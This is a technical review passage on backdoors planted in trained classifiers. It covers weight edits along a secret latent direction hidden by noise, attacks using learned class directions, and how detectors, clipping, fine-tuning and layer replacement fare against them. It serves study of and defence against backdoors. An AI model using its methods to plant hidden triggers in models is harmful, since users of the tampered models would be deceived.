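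### Extending the proof to trained classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around the missing distribution by creating one. Their attack edits only the linear layers at the end of a trained classifier. ResNet-18 has only one, the final layer. The attacker designs a trigger that moves the latent representation along a secret direction $s$, then changes each class's weights $w_j$ to

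$$w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s .$$

Here $\eta_j$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate, and $\xi_j$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The target class gets the largest $\xi_j$, so moving along $s$ raises its score the most. The proof uses $\eta_j$ to define the clean model, which is the original network with $\eta_j$ added but without the spike. Adding $\eta_j$ doesn't help the attack.

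The theorem applies when $k$ is at most $\sqrt d$, the attacker alters $t$ weight vectors in a layer, and $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ becomes small relative to $k\sqrt{\ln d/t}$ as $d$ grows. Any efficient test then flags the backdoored network and the noisy reference at rates whose difference shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that sparse component detection is computationally hard. To show that the reference is clean, Choudhary and colleagues also assume that the original network classifies almost all images by a clear margin, and that the noise is too weak to overcome that margin. In their tests, the original and the reference classified 97.2% to 99.97% of images the same way.

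On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for ViT-Small, a vision transformer. The trigger succeeded on only 1.8% of images in the clean ResNet-18, so almost all of its effect on the backdoored ResNet-18 came from the edited weights. Choudhary and colleagues report that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, but their detailed results show a loss of 0.2 points for ViT-Small. ResNet-18 had the largest loss, from 86.8% to 78.3%. On SVHN, ResNet-18 lost 9.1 points.

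Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn were also tested on ten backdoored and ten reference networks for each of nine combinations of architecture and dataset. On average, the share of networks a detector flagged differed by 0.12 between the backdoored and reference groups, where 1 would be perfect detection. FeatureRE flagged either every network or none in eight of the nine combinations. Neural Cleanse's average difference was 0.14, about what guessing would produce with so few networks. Unicorn sometimes did better. On SVHN with ResNet-18, it flagged 90% of the backdoored networks, but also 40% of the reference ones.

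These results are weak support for the theorem, because all three detectors search for a trigger and none looks for a sparse direction in the weights. The tested networks are also far outside the theorem's range. For ResNet-18, with $k = 22$, $\theta$ was between about 9,200 and 25,600, far above $k\sqrt{\ln d/t}$, which is about 17 for ten classes. The limit should be even lower than 17, since ordinary principal component analysis works once $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{512/10}$, or about 7. In a typical weight vector, the planted component was four to seven times as long as the noise meant to hide it. The theorem is supposed to hold even against a defender who knows the original weights, but here that defender could subtract them and find the direction easily.

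The backdoored network also lost accuracy, while the reference ResNet-18 kept its 86.8% on CIFAR-10, so measuring accuracy would often be enough to tell them apart. Choudhary and colleagues argue only that $\theta/k$ did not rise with $d$ across their three architectures, which is compatible with the condition for very large networks. A user who downloads the model doesn't have the original weights and may find the backdoor hard to detect, but the proof doesn't establish this for the networks tested.

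### Which clean network to compare with

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* raises a different objection, which would apply even if the spike were weak enough. The proof compares the backdoored network with a network that has added noise, which ordinary training does not produce. A test might distinguish both networks from ordinarily trained ones.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy network is a suitable reference because it produces the same outputs as the original and therefore has no backdoor, so a correct detector must classify it as clean. A detector that can't distinguish it from the backdoored network must either miss the backdoor or raise false alarms on clean networks.

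This way of hiding a backdoor works if the detector has to be right about every possible clean network. Someone screening downloads can accept a detector that raises few false alarms on the networks people actually distribute. Honest developers seldom add Gaussian noise to the last layer of a finished classifier, so a defender who can recognise that noise can reject every network that contains it, whether or not the noise has a spike. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but whether the noise is recognisable among trained weights is an open question.

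### Using directions the network has already learned

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also describes an attack that needs no noisy reference. A network that can tell ships from trucks already has a direction in its latent space that separates them. The attacker estimates this direction from images of the two classes, keeps its largest entries, and rescales the weights so that they vary more along it. The attacker then designs a faint trigger that pushes ships along this direction. The researchers insert an extra linear layer for this purpose and later merge it into the output layer, so the architecture doesn't change.

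The table shows results for ResNet-18, in percent. Clipping is a defence that limits every weight to a fixed range.

| Source and target class | ASR, clean network | ASR, backdoored network | Clean accuracy, before → after the attack | ASR after pruning | ASR after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer → horse (CIFAR-10) | 64 | 90 | 94 → 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Ship → truck (CIFAR-10) | 33 | 93 | 94 → 91 | 93 | 92 |
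| Basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 19 | 96 | 98 → 98 | 100 | 73 |
| Erythroblast → basophil (blood cells) | 49 | 90 | 98 → 97 | 66 | 54 |
| Lymphocytes → debris (tissue) | 27 | 88 | 93 → 87 | 99 | 35 |

Neural Cleanse did not detect any of these backdoors, and the researchers conclude that no defence they tried neutralised the attack without ruining the network. But in two cases, clipping brought the ASR close to the rate at which the trigger works without a backdoor (first column). For erythroblasts, the ASR was 54% after clipping and 49% in a clean network, so clipping removed almost all of the backdoor's own effect.

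Sparse component detection is hard only if the defender doesn't know the direction, but here a defender with clean images of each class can estimate it as the attacker did, and ten classes give only 45 pairs to try. The researchers accept this but conjecture that the defender would still fail, because trained weights already vary strongly along many learned directions and one more would look normal. They assume that the defender cannot train clean networks for comparison, and they don't know how strong the spike can be before it becomes detectable.

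### Late weights and convolutional channels

On ResNet-18, both attacks plant the backdoor in the linear weights that follow the 512 final channels and leave the trained convolutional layers unchanged, so neither shows that spreading a trigger across convolutional channels makes it undetectable. Grond does change the convolutional layers, but no comparable proof exists for it.

In theory, the gap between slow and fast methods is widest for directions that use an intermediate number of coordinates, not for fully spread ones. When a direction uses all 512, ordinary principal component analysis is close to the best possible test. Choudhary and colleagues experimented with a direction that crossed many channels and was sparse only after they rotated the coordinates to fit it. Every direction is sparse in some rotated coordinates, so this kind of sparsity doesn't indicate how the trigger shift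 is distributed over the channels.

The theorem also assumes that the defender has no triggered images, whose average latent representation could reveal the secret direction.

Attackers who poison training data have less scope to hide a backdoor this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the rule that defines a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the backdoored model does. The attacker couldn't have planted a rule that was too hard to learn from examples.

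Kaneko's proof applies to reconstructing the rule after the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, so it doesn't make the backdoor easier to discover. It also doesn't cover direct edits to the weights or attacks such as Adap-Blend, where the triggers used in training are weaker than those used later. Kaneko's experiments were on language models.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

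A defender can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands without checking for germs, and presents a method based on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and returns only the last digit of the sum, but is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, a user can pick a random digit, such as 8, and run the program on 3 + 8, which gives 1, and on 4 − 8, which gives 6. Running it on 1 + 6 then gives 7. All three outputs are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random digits and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Sabotaging the program's output for 3 + 4 therefore achieves little, because the user almost never runs the program on that input directly.

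The same idea can work for a classifier if the true labels follow a rule that relates the label of one input to the labels of random other inputs. The defender then queries the model only on inputs that look like random data, where a model with good average accuracy is mostly right. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, averages the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the same input. An attacker can make the model wrong on all inputs near the original without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

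Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their method works when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. They make no assumptions about the model and need only its outputs. But nobody has shown that the labels for photographs follow such a pattern, so the method offers no guarantee for image classifiers yet.

Fine-tuning needs no such rule, but its results are mixed. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the final linear layers of their backdoored networks for 20 passes over a small set of clean images (about 500 for CIFAR-10). The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning, in percent. ConvNet is a small network with two convolutional layers.

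| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 99.5 → over 99 | 75.5 → 71.1 | 75.0 → 4.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 → 40.3 | 80.4 → 3.1 | 60.8 → 21.9 |
| ViT-Small | 99.6 → over 99 | 95.5 → 63.6 | 70.8 → 56.2 |

Fine-tuning almost completely removed the backdoor from ResNet-18 on SVHN, where the trigger works on about 1% of images even in a clean network. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning had almost no effect on the backdoor in the other two architectures. Clean accuracy is a poor measure of whether fine-tuning has worked, because it often recovers within one pass while the backdoor remains.

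A defender who suspects this kind of attack could discard the final layer and train a new one on clean images, instead of fine-tuning the attacker's weights. In ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has only about 5,000 weights, and the convolutional layers that supply its inputs are intact. Replacing the layer would remove the spike, however well the attacker had hidden it. It would probably do little against Grond, because Grond's trigger already makes the convolutional layers produce features that resemble the target class.
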